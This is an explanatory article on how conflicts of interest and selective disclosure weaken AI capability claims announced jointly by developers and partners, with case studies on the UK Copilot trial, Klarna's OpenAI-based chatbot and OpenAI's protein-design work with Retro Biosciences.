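# Conflicts of interest in AI capability claims announced by developers and their commercial partners

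## How much a joint announcement proves

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers often announce a system's capabilities jointly with an organisation that has used it, such as a customer, a research laboratory or a firm in which they hold shares. In one example from late 2024, the British Government Digital Service, which runs trials of commercial AI tools for the civil service, arranged for 20,000 officials to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would amount to 13 days over a working year. Microsoft posted the report on its own British site, so buyer and seller both publicised the same figure.

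The 26-minute figure came from a survey near the end of the three-month trial, which 7,115 people answered. Staff picked the range of minutes they thought Copilot saved them each day, and the analysts averaged the midpoints of those ranges, capped at an hour. The Government Digital Service acknowledged that the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consider them alongside other research on how reliable such figures are. The number may still be about right, but how far to believe it depends on who made the claim and how they made it.

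A *joint claim* is a statement about what an AI system achieved that its developer and a partner publish together, or that one of them publishes with the other's agreement. The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or, like Microsoft here, the product around it. The *partner* is the customer, laboratory or firm that used the system and shares in the announcement. Either can have a *conflict of interest*, meaning that it gains if the result it reports is favourable, whether or not the gain changed the report. A *material connection* is a payment, shareholding, discount or other tie that would change how much weight a reader gives an endorsement. The term comes from American advertising law, and the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) count business and family relationships, free products and early access among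 such ties.

The *baseline* is the result without the AI system, or with the previous best method, against which a claimed gain is measured. In the Copilot survey, it was each official's own guess at how long the work would have taken without Copilot. *Selective disclosure* means publishing the favourable trials, measures or comparisons and leaving out the rest, which can happen even when every published figure is correct. *Pre-registration* makes this harder because researchers file their question, main measure and planned analysis in a dated public record before they know the results, so outsiders can notice if a trial goes unreported. *Independent replication* is a repeat of the test by people who have no stake in the result and are free to publish whatever they find.

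### What each side can gain

The developer's most obvious gain from a joint announcement is sales. Business buyers want to hear from other businesses, and developers spend heavily on the firms that resell and install their products. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $2.7 billion on these channel partners in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Caps A Breakout Year For Its Claude Partner Network* (Millward, 2026). Joint announcements also reach investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion, so a one per cent change in investors' expectations is worth $20 billion.

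Governments are a third audience, both as buyers and as regulators. The British Copilot trial was part of an official initiative to drive AI adoption across the public sector, so officials had a policy use for its result before anything was measured. Developers' policy interests can also favour negative claims about their models, since evidence that a model is dangerous can support an argument for the kind of regulation they prefer.

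Partners' gains vary more. Some partners sell the product themselves. IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that includes joint initiatives to bring products to market and industry-specific versions for banks, governments and retailers. IBM's revenue from that work depends on customers believing that OpenAI's models do what the two companies say. A partner can also be both seller and user. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that the business-software company ServiceNow would build more OpenAI models into the products it sells and give ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex to its own employees. If ServiceNow later reports that its staff work faster with these tools, it will be a customer reporting on a supplier whose models are also in the products it sells.

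Other partners gain through a higher share price, or hope to before a public offering. The gain can be large even when nobody has made a claim about capability. When the cloud company Akamai signed an $11.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic, its shares rose 22% in extended trading, according to KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*. Akamai also issued Anthropic a warrant, a right to acquire shares, that could give it up to 5% of the company. A developer with such a holding profits from its partner's good news. An equally common worry is that a partner owns part of the developer, so the value of its assets rises whenever the developer impresses investors.

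Discounts and early access are less visible benefits. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give United States government buyers 40% off several Claude products, according to its *Partnerships* page. A discounted customer's satisfaction reflects a price that other buyers may not get, and a customer who wants the discount renewed has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even though the discount does not oblige anyone to praise the product.

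All of these are gains to a company, but an executive's personal gain can differ from the company's. If an executive is paid mostly in shares, a favourable announcement may lift the share price within days, whereas the company bears the cost of a disappointing system over years, by which time the executive may have sold the shares or left. An executive may also personally own part of the other company in the deal, and readers would not learn this from a press release that disclosed only a commercial relationship between the two companies. The Federal Trade Commission draws a similar distinction in its example of a physician who praises an anti-snoring product on television. The Commission reasons that viewers expect the company to have paid the physician to appear, but don't expect the physician to own part of the company, so the advertisement has to disclose the ownership.

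### How far a report should move belief

The *evidentiary weight* of a report is how far it should move a reasonable person's belief. One way to measure it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report was equally likely either way, so it gives the reader no evidence about the claim.

Suppose that before any announcement, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system delivers some gain, which is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. A company then reports the gain. If such a report would appear 60% of the time when the gain is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 3, and the report triples the odds to 1.29, a probability of about 56%. A second report with the same ratio, from people who ran their own test on their own data, triples the odds again to 3.86, a probability of about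 79%. These numbers, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative.

The second report had a factor of 3 because it could have come out differently. A partner's signature on a joint press release is weaker evidence. If the developer and partner are describing the same data and both benefit from a good result, the partner will almost certainly agree once the developer has decided to announce success, whether or not the gain is real. The partner's signature therefore has a ratio of about 1, and belief stays at about 56%. The partner would add evidence by recalculating the result from the raw records, since a recalculation can fail, but most readers of an announcement can't tell whether that happened.

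A conflict of interest weakens an announcement as evidence by raising the chance that it would be made even if the gain were not real. Suppose the chance of an announcement is still 60% when the gain is real, but the two companies are so keen on good news that they would find something to announce half the time when it is not. The ratio of the two chances falls to 1.2, and belief in the gain moves only from 30% to 34%, even though neither company has lied.

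*The Strategic Impact of References in Business Markets* (Godes, 2012) contains a mathematical model in which customer references show the same pattern. A manufacturer with a new technology and two possible customers can commit itself to passing on early customers' experience to later ones. This commitment could in principle signal that the technology is good, but a good firm has to give early customers large discounts to set itself apart from a bad one. In one version of the model, firms therefore do better by fostering references whatever their quality. Good and bad firms are then equally likely to have a reference programme, so its existence has a ratio of 1. Godes also found conditions, with some randomness in what the firm itself knows, under which good and bad firms do separate, so a reference programme can sometimes be evidence of quality.

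The difference between 56% and 79% depends on whether the second report is independent, and paying somebody else to write it does not guarantee that it is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the outside groups that test AI models and notes that they may have conflicts of interest when the developers they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that regulators make companies fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator or influence the outcome. On that view, the power to choose the evaluator matters more than the payment. This fits the arithmetic, because an evaluator who expects to lose the next contract over a bad result has a reason to announce a good one regardless of what the tests show.

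A conflict of interest is also weak evidence about the quality of a study's method. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, calls the controlled studies by the vendor GitHub methodologically rigorous but still advises readers to weight them as vendor-funded work. It applies the same caution to productivity estimates from the consultancy McKinsey, which sells help with adopting AI. A careful experiment can have a high likelihood ratio on its own and a much lower one once readers account for the sponsor's choice to publish it.

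### Choosing which results to show

Suppose a developer pilots a tool with 20 customers, the tool does nothing, and each pilot has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that no pilot looks successful is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So about 64% of the time at least one pilot looks successful, and the developer can issue a joint announcement with that customer in which every number is accurate.

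How much a successful pilot proves depends on how many pilots were run, which the announcement may omit. Suppose each pilot would succeed 80% of the time if the tool worked and 5% of the time if it didn't. A success in the only pilot run would have a likelihood ratio of 80 to 5, or 16, and would raise a reader's probability that the tool works from 30% to about 87%. A success picked from 20 pilots has a ratio of only about 1.6, because a working tool would almost surely produce at least one success and a useless tool would produce at least one 64% of the time. That raises the probability only to 40%. A reader who learned that 19 of the 20 pilots had failed would conclude that the tool did nothing, since a useless tool would be expected to succeed once in 20 pilots.

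Joint announcements can feature unusually good results without anyone intending to deceive. A developer with thousands of customers has thousands of informal pilots running, and a marketing department looking for a success story will naturally call the happiest customer. Selection can also happen within a single pilot, when the companies choose which measure to report, which months to cover and which staff to count.

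People do not correct well for selective disclosure, even with help. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students at two New York universities. A player called the sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew lettered balls from it. A's made up 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% in a yellow one. The sender then showed some of the drawn balls to a receiver, who guessed the urn's colour. The sender earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red, and the receiver earned more for accuracy. Some senders could show only one ball, after drawing 1, 10 or 50 depending on their group.

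On those proportions, a lone A is 4.5 times as probable from a red urn as from a yellow one. If the sender draws 10 balls and shows the best, the ratio drops to about 1.5. With 50 balls it is practically 1, because nearly every yellow urn will yield at least one A. Most senders did show their best balls. Receivers grew more sceptical as the number of draws rose, but not sceptical enough. In the groups with 10 and 50 draws, they overestimated the chance of red by 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with the best possible guess given how senders actually behaved. These receivers knew how many balls the sender had drawn. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory often only the sender knows that number, so readers of a corporate announcement have a harder task than the students did.

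In the experiment, a minority of senders refused to show a flattering ball from a yellow urn even though refusing cost them money, and because of them the messages carried more information than the theory predicted. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves that the highest results from a larger pool can be more or less informative than the same quantity of random data, depending on how the data are distributed. But readers can correct for the selection only if they know the size of the pool. Requiring a company to publish a result does little if the company still chooses which one. Farina and colleagues reach this conclusion about mandatory disclosure when the sender has much more evidence than it can show. Medicine came to require trial registration partly for this reason, after comparisons showed that sponsored drug trials favoured the sponsor's product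 more often than other trials did.

### When a customer's word is worth more

There is a good argument that a joint claim deserves more belief than the developer's word alone. The customer spends its own money on the product and knows its own operations, including what the work cost before the AI system arrived, which the developer can usually only guess. A false claim would also risk the customer's reputation with its shareholders, staff and regulators.

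A customer's praise is strong evidence that a product works when the customer pays full price, owns no stake in the developer and would lose by exaggerating, because such a customer would seldom praise a product that failed. A hospital that overstates what a tool does, for example, may cut staff it still needs. The evidence is weaker when those conditions don't hold. A customer on a steep discount has risked less, and one that resells the product may recover through sales what it loses by exaggerating. Even without these ties, the manager who speaks for the customer is often the one who chose the product, and admitting that it failed means admitting a bad purchase.

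Hada, Grewal and Lilien (2013), in *Purchasing Managers' Perceived Bias in Supplier-Selected Referrals*, studied how professional buyers respond to reference customers chosen by the supplier. In their experiment, purchasing managers perceived less bias when an otherwise positive referral included something negative, and more experienced managers perceived less bias than novices did. Both findings concern how biased the referrals seemed, not whether they were actually biased. A supplier that knows the first finding can advise its reference customers to mention a small fault, which will raise readers' trust even though the supplier still selects the customers.

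Customers can also be sincere and mistaken. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on software written with AI, cites a vendor-commissioned survey of more than 200 technology leaders at large companies. Of these, 92% were confident that AI-generated code was ready for use in live systems, and 81% reported more problems linked to that code in live systems. An announcement that quoted only the first figure would have been accurate about what customers believed, but it would have left out problems in their own operations, which customers are supposed to know better than anyone else.

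The Copilot trial shows what a customer can add by examining a product closely. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 public bodies in the government-wide trial, separately evaluated its own 1,000 licences. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), its analysts asked licence-holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task, the time it took with Copilot and the time they thought it would have taken without it. If someone had discarded the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available, the analysts counted the time as a loss. They also interviewed colleagues who had no licence and watched a few people do set tasks.

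Satisfaction was high, at 72%, and most kinds of task showed small time savings. But the department found no evidence that the savings improved productivity, and colleagues without licences noticed no improvement in those who had them. The evaluation could have missed a real gain in productivity, because only 32% of licence-holders returned a diary, about 70% of licences went to volunteers, and the group without licences was tiny. Still, it is hard to see who at the department gained from a lukewarm result, and a buyer's lukewarm report on a product it already uses is more credible than a buyer's report of success.

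## Klarna and OpenAI: a chatbot said to do the work of 700 agents

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company best known for its buy-now-pay-later loans, announced the first month's results of a customer-service chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Klarna (2024) reported that the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna estimated that the chatbot would improve its profit by $40 million in 2024.

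Klarna's press release quoted Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who placed Klarna at the forefront of OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story on its website, repeats the release's figures word for word. Neither company explained how the figures were measured. OpenAI's repetition of them, like a partner's endorsement in a press release, therefore adds almost no evidence for Klarna's original claims.

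Klarna's chief executive and co-founder, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the figure of 700 soon afterwards in an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought its customer service from outside suppliers rather than employing agents itself. Siemiatkowski said it had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. He also said he had published the numbers partly to make policymakers aware that AI was already changing work.

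### Trying to rebuild the 700

Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 agents gives about 3,290 each for the month. If each conversation took 11 minutes and agents handled them one at a time, that would be about 600 hours of work per agent, while a full-time agent works around 160 hours a month. By this estimate the chatbot did the work of more than 2,600 people, so Klarna's figure of 700 looks too low.

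The 11 minutes most likely ran from the customer's first message to the end of the chat, including any waiting. Chat agents usually have several conversations open at once. An agent with four open, each lasting 11 minutes, finishes one every 2 minutes and 45 seconds, or about 3,490 in a 160-hour month. That is close to 3,290, so the 700 figure could be right.

Siemiatkowski's own staffing numbers imply a higher figure. If 2.3 million chats were two-thirds of the total, the total was about 3.45 million a month. Divided among the 3,000 agents Klarna used to need, that is 1,150 each, and at that rate 2.3 million chats would occupy 2,000 agents. Klarna claimed 700, about a third of that. Several things could explain the difference. The chatbot probably got the easiest questions, the agents may also have answered phone calls and emails, and customers may have started more chats once replies were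 instant.

Human agents may also have finished some of the chatbot's conversations. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately, then quickly passed him to human support. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Orosz called it a filter in front of customer service. If Klarna counted chats that a person had to finish, the chatbot would have saved less of its agents' time than the count suggests.

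The published figures are therefore consistent with 700 agents, but also with much higher or lower numbers. To reproduce Klarna's estimate, a reader would need to know how many chats the assistant finished alone, how much working time agents had spent on similar chats and how many chats they handled at once. Klarna published none of these. The estimate could be honest and careful, but nobody outside the company could check it.

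The comparisons with human agents have a related problem, because the two groups may not have been answering the same questions. If the assistant mostly told people whether a payment had gone through while human agents dealt with disputes, its questions were simpler. Simple questions are quicker to answer and probably leave customers happier, so a chatbot that only matched the human satisfaction score might be doing worse than people would on the same questions. Simpler questions could also explain part of the gap between 2 and 11 minutes. The fall in repeat inquiries, which Klarna credited to greater accuracy, could include customers who gave up. A fair comparison would have used human agents' results on the kinds of questions the assistant now handled.

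### What each side stood to gain

Klarna had a strong reason to impress investors in early 2024. Its valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, according to a Fortune (2024) report that November on the company's first formal step towards a stock-market listing. In February, the day after the chatbot announcement, Fortune (2024) had already mentioned reports that Klarna was considering a "blockbuster" initial public offering, the first sale of its shares to the public.

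In August 2024, as it reported a first-half profit, Klarna repeated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 people, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). When it filed publicly for its stock market offering in March 2025, Klarna (2025) described itself to investors as an "AI-powered" payments network.

Klarna completed the offering on 10 September 2025 at $40 a share, which valued it at about $15.1 billion. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* records that the company sold 5 million new shares, while existing shareholders sold 29.3 million of theirs, worth about $1.2 billion at the offer price. Most of the money raised therefore went to existing shareholders. The largest of them, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, had gained $2.7 billion on its investment, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital Reaps $2.7 Billion Gain on Klarna Bet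 in IPO* (2025). Sequoia had also helped to publicise the chatbot by interviewing Siemiatkowski on its podcast, in the episode *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, whose full title includes the 700 figure.

Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski owned about 7% of Klarna and sold no shares in the offering. He still had an immediate use for a high share price. A month before the offering, he had pledged a stake worth roughly $980 million at the offer price as security for a $112 million loan, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna CEO's $1 Billion Stock Pledge Pays Off on Wealth Rise* (2025).

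The offering also gave Klarna a reason to be careful, because securities law penalises companies that mislead investors and a prospectus would soon disclose its costs. That reason applies more strongly to a figure that investors can check against the accounts, such as a saving in dollars, than to an "equivalent" number of agents.

Siemiatkowski also had a stake in OpenAI through Flat Capital, an investment company that he and his wife, Nina, founded in 2013 and that later listed on a Swedish exchange. On 2 May 2023, almost ten months before the chatbot announcement, Flat Capital disclosed in *Flat investerar 32 MSEK i OpenAI* (2023) that it was investing $3 million in OpenAI. The notice introduced OpenAI as if shareholders had not heard of it before, so this was probably Flat's first purchase.

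The stake was therefore public when Klarna and OpenAI announced their results, but only in a Swedish-language notice from a third company. Klarna did not mention it in the press release, nor did OpenAI in the customer story. A reader of either would have taken Siemiatkowski for an ordinary satisfied customer. The Federal Trade Commission's example of the physician who owns shares concerns the same kind of omission.

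Siemiatkowski had much less money at stake in OpenAI than in Klarna. At the offer price, a 1% rise in Klarna's shares was worth about $9.8 million to him. Flat's original $3 million investment in OpenAI would have had to more than quadruple to gain that much, and he would have shared the profit with Flat's other shareholders. The OpenAI holding probably had little influence on the announcement, but readers can judge that for themselves only if someone discloses it.

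Flat Capital's stake in OpenAI also grew. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, the hardware company of the designer Jony Ive, with shares. Flat had bought into io six months earlier, so its io stake would become OpenAI stock, as Bort (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO and Sutter Hill take victory lap*. By the end of that year OpenAI was among Flat's largest holdings, according to Flat's *Annual Report 2025*. Klarna was too, because Siemiatkowski had transferred his own Klarna shares to Flat in October. In April 2026 Flat sold its whole OpenAI position along with other AI and software holdings. The group had cost 193 million Swedish kronor and sold for about 720 million. Flat did not give a separate return for OpenAI.

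The two companies also shared an investor, through whom Siemiatkowski first approached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. He told Altman that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to a Fortune article quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot*. OpenAI's customer story describes Klarna as the first European company to launch a plugin for ChatGPT. This early position was valuable to Klarna, which sells itself to investors as a leader in AI, and publicly criticizing OpenAI would have put it at risk.

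### Reversal or adjustment

In May 2025, two months after the public filing, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that his cost-cutting had gone too far. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reported that Klarna would recruit people so that customers could always speak to a human. Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Many news outlets took this to mean that the chatbot had failed.

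It can reasonably be called a reversal. Only three months earlier, Siemiatkowski had said that AI could already do every job that humans do, and in December 2024 the company had been advertising that it had hired nobody for a year. The admission of lower quality is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the chatbot satisfied customers as well as people did. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later said that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI, according to CX Dive (2025). The admission is more credible than the original claim, because a chief executive who is about to sell shares on the strength of AI savings has little to gain by saying that the savings went too far, though a promise that customers can always reach a person has some marketing value.

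Klarna's changes look much more like an adjustment. It kept the chatbot and began the recruitment drive with two agents, who worked remotely and chose their own hours. Siemiatkowski hoped that people like them would eventually replace the "few thousand" human agents whom Klarna still hired through outside suppliers. His remark about quality is ambiguous. He went on to talk about investing in human support, so he may have been criticising cheap outsourced service as much as AI. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left.

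According to *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Siemiatkowski replied a week later that the chatbot was getting more work and had begun to handle harder questions, such as why Klarna had refused someone a service. He also conceded that he tended to predict things would happen in three months when they would probably take three years. ITPro reported that he has since called human service "a VIP thing", which would leave most ordinary inquiries to the chatbot.

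The reversal in spring 2025 was mainly of Siemiatkowski's broad predictions about AI replacing human work. Klarna's February 2024 announcement was narrower and told customers they could still choose a live agent, so hiring more people does not contradict it. The satisfaction score has been the weakest part of the original claim since May 2025, because customers could have been equally happy with the chatbot and the human agents while getting poor service from both.

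In early 2024, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna's need had dropped from 3,000 agents to a little over 2,000. Fifteen months later, he referred to a "few thousand" outsourced agents, which fits either number. The simplest test of the 700-agent claim would have been to count the agents Klarna's suppliers provided before and after the launch.

### The later figures

In his reply to the critics, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, which would previously have taken about 800 people. These 2025 figures work out to 1,625 errands per person, about half the 3,290 conversations per person implied by the February 2024 figures of 2.3 million conversations and 700 agents. At the 2024 rate, 1.3 million errands would be the work of about 400 agents.

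The number of chats went down while the number of agents they supposedly replaced went up. This is not necessarily an error. Klarna may count several conversations as one errand, harder questions take agents longer, and the first month may have been unusually busy. But the public cannot tell how much of the difference came from a change in the work and how much from a change in the counting.

Klarna's other figures were the same as in the assistant's first month. The company told Kantrowitz that the assistant covered two-thirds of customer-service chats, matched human agents on satisfaction, received 25% fewer repeat inquiries and took 2 minutes where agents took 11. All four figures are unlikely to have stayed the same for over a year while the assistant took on more complex work, so Klarna may have been repeating the old results.

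On Klarna's third-quarter earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski raised the estimate again, saying the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reported. That comes to about $70,000 per agent if it was a single year's saving, or about $40,000 per agent per year if it was the total since the launch. The original forecast of $40 million for 700 agents works out to about $57,000 per agent. Any of these figures could be right, depending on what Klarna paid its suppliers and whether it subtracted what it paid OpenAI.

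The best evidence about costs comes from Klarna's prospectus. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter on financial technology, pointed out that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The chatbot launched in early 2024, so costs fell by $47 million (about 16%) the year before the launch and by $37 million (about 15%) the year of the launch. If costs had kept falling at the 2023 rate, they would have reached about $201 million in 2024 without any help from the chatbot.

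Klarna's workforce shrank by 21% in 2023 and by another 21% in 2024, and the company cited its use of AI as one of the reasons in its filing (Banking Dive, 2025). The 2023 decline came before the chatbot, and the 700 agents were never on Klarna's payroll, so the decline cannot confirm the claim about agents.

The cost figures are also inconclusive. The value of purchases through Klarna rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024, which would normally bring more inquiries, and the company might have run out of easy savings after 2023. Siemiatkowski told CBS that agents already had an AI tool to help them before the chatbot arrived, so AI may account for part of the earlier fall in costs. The cost category also includes work other than chat. The chatbot could have saved the full $40 million relative to Klarna's budget without making the accounts look much different.

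The claim that a chatbot could take a large share of a big company's customer-service chats has held up best. Klarna still uses the system and says it has given the chatbot harder work. The company also remains interested in the idea. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that shops and handles returns, which it announced in *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026).

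Klarna's share price is a poor guide to the chatbot's effect. Flat Capital bought more Klarna shares in August 2026 at an average of $14.37 (Flat Capital, 2026), far below the $40 that the public had paid eleven months earlier. But Klarna attributed its 2025 loss to credit losses and the cost of paying staff in shares, neither of which has much to do with the chatbot. The $40 million forecast remains unconfirmed because it was for a saving against a budget that Klarna did not publish.

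## Retro Biosciences and Red Queen Bio: partners in which OpenAI or its chief executive holds a stake

Klarna's chief executive owned a small indirect stake in OpenAI, whereas with Retro Biosciences and Red Queen Bio, OpenAI or its chief executive had invested in the partner. Sam Altman had personally put $180 million into Retro, and OpenAI had led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI announced a laboratory result with each of these biology start-ups, with headline increases of 50-fold for Retro and 79-fold for Red Queen Bio.

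### Turning skin cells back into stem cells

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a skin cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it. The biologist Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for discovering that four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, can return an adult cell to a state from which it can develop into almost any kind of cell. Researchers hope to use the stem cells produced by this process, called reprogramming, to treat blindness, diabetes and other conditions. Retro, a San Francisco company that wants to add ten years to the human lifespan, also hopes the same proteins can make old cells behave like young ones.

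Reprogramming typically converts fewer than 1 in 1,000 cells and can take three weeks or more, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025). OpenAI contributed a model called GPT-4b micro. It started with a small version of GPT-4o, a general model used in ChatGPT, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn to propose new proteins much as it proposes sentences.

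Retro's scientists asked the model to redesign two of the four proteins, SOX2 and KLF4. They tested the designs in human fibroblasts (cells from skin and connective tissue) and looked for *markers*, molecules that appear as a cell turns into a stem cell. Some markers, such as SSEA-4, appear early, and others, such as TRA-1-60 and NANOG, appear late.

More than 30% of the SOX2 designs tested outperformed the natural protein at producing key markers, even though they differed from it, on average, in more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. For KLF4, 14 designs beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round. OpenAI reported this as a hit rate of nearly 50%, so Retro must have tested about 30. For comparison, OpenAI cited hit rates below 10% in traditional screens and an earlier attempt on KLF4 in which experts changed single amino acids and had one success in 19.

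The hit rates are better evidence for the model than the headline 50-fold figure. Random changes to a third of a protein would usually ruin it, so a model whose designs worked 30% of the time had learned something useful. This evidence is a little weaker because most of SOX2 and KLF4 has no fixed structure, and such regions probably tolerate more change than folded ones. OpenAI also counted a design as a hit if it produced more markers than the baseline, without saying how much more, and the traditional screens came from other laboratories that may have used a different threshold. OpenAI did not say how many SOX2 designs Retro tested, or whether anyone discarded unpromising designs before the test.

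### A 50-fold gain over a baseline near zero

OpenAI's headline claim was that the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times as much expression of stem-cell markers as the natural ones. It did not say which marker, day or mixture of proteins the figure came from. It did report that on day 10 the two late markers were abundant in cells treated with the new proteins but undetectable in cells treated with the natural ones.

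A multiple is the new result divided by the old one, so it becomes unstable as the old one approaches zero. Suppose a laboratory examines 1,000 cells from each group on day 10 and finds a late marker in 50 of the cells that received the new proteins. The gain is 50-fold if one cell in the comparison group has the marker, but 25-fold if two do. One additional cell, which could easily be a measurement error, therefore halves the reported gain. If no cell in the comparison group has the marker, the multiple is undefined because the divisor is zero.

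When the comparison value is zero, laboratories sometimes replace it with the smallest amount they could have detected and report "more than" some multiple. That multiple depends on how many cells they examined. Fifty cells in 1,000 against none would be "more than 50-fold", and 500 cells in 10,000 against none would be "more than 500-fold", although the proteins work equally well in both cases. OpenAI's 50-fold figure may instead come from an early marker, which the natural proteins do produce, but the reader has no way to tell.

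The choice of day also affects the multiple. The natural proteins can need three weeks or more to reprogram cells, so on day 10 they can be less than halfway done. OpenAI reported that late markers appeared several days sooner with the new proteins. If the natural proteins had caught up by day 20, the day-10 multiple would still be enormous, but the real advantage would be a few days saved, which is useful but different from a 50-fold gain. A fairer measure of efficiency would be the number of finished stem-cell colonies each mixture produced from the same number of starting cells after three or four weeks. OpenAI did not report that measure.

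Few readers would distinguish marker expression from efficiency, and OpenAI itself switched between the two terms. In May 2026, NDTV's *Sam Altman's Anti-Ageing Bet* reported that the AI-assisted approach had significantly improved efficiency. A reader who applied the 50-fold figure to the usual conversion rate of under 0.1% might conclude that up to 5% of cells now become stem cells, which OpenAI never claimed.

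OpenAI's strongest figures are percentages with no numerical comparison. In a later test, the researchers used messenger RNA instead of a virus to deliver the new proteins to a different type of cell, taken from three donors over 50 years old. More than 30% of the cells began to show key markers within seven days. In the colonies formed by day 12, over 85% of cells had switched on their own copies of important stem-cell genes. These percentages are hard to interpret without a figure for the natural proteins in the same cells with the same delivery method, because messenger RNA might itself work better than a virus. OpenAI wrote only that the results beat those of conventional stem-cell lines from contract laboratories, and it gave no numbers for those lines.

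OpenAI also announced that the new proteins improved the repair of damaged DNA. Researchers damaged fibroblasts with a drug, then treated them with one of two new mixtures, with the natural proteins, or with a harmless control protein. Each new mixture could be compared with the natural proteins and with the control, and the company gave p-values for three of these four comparisons. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one.) OpenAI gave none for the second new mixture against the natural proteins, perhaps because the difference was not statistically significant. The claim that the new proteins repair DNA better than the natural ones therefore rests on a single p-value of 0.04. If there were no real differences and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 19% of the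 time.

### Who repeated the experiments

OpenAI wrote that replication across several donors, cell types and delivery methods had validated the finding. The partners did this work themselves, and the page lists only OpenAI and Retro contributors. The "three independent experiments" behind the combined result were three separate runs by the same team. Repeating an experiment this way is good practice and rules out a chance result in one dish of cells, but not a mistake the team makes every time, such as using a poorly prepared batch of the natural proteins. The partners also still decide what to publish.

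The partners also checked that the new stem cells could develop into all three basic tissue types of an embryo and had normal-looking chromosomes. Several kinds of test therefore indicate that the redesigned proteins produce stem cells, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

OpenAI said it was publishing to make the findings "discoverable and replicable", but it did not release the new proteins' amino-acid sequences or the raw data, and no paper appears to have followed. GPT-4b micro is not broadly available, so outside scientists can't make the same proteins or use the model to design similar ones. Retro has a commercial reason to keep the sequences secret, since they might become part of a treatment. But it could apply for a patent first and publish afterwards, as drug companies often do.

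### Altman's stake in Retro

Retro announced $180 million in funding in April 2022 without naming the investor. MIT Technology Review revealed in March 2023 that the money had come from Altman, as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune. Retro had hidden his involvement because it worried that his name would be a distraction, according to Gizmodo. As of May 2026, he was still the company's only angel investor, according to Contrary Research.

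OpenAI disclosed that Altman is an investor in Retro in the final lines of its August 2025 announcement, below the list of contributors and the acknowledgements. In the same short note, OpenAI stated that GPT-4b micro is a research model and not broadly available, and that its research team formed the collaboration.

This disclosure is fuller than what Klarna or OpenAI told readers about Siemiatkowski's stake in OpenAI. It makes the tie public on the same page as the claim and implies that Altman did not arrange the partnership. But it does not give the size of the investment, and "an investor" could describe someone who owns a fraction of a per cent. It comes after about two thousand words on the result, and most people who hear of the 50-fold gain will have read a headline or news story instead.

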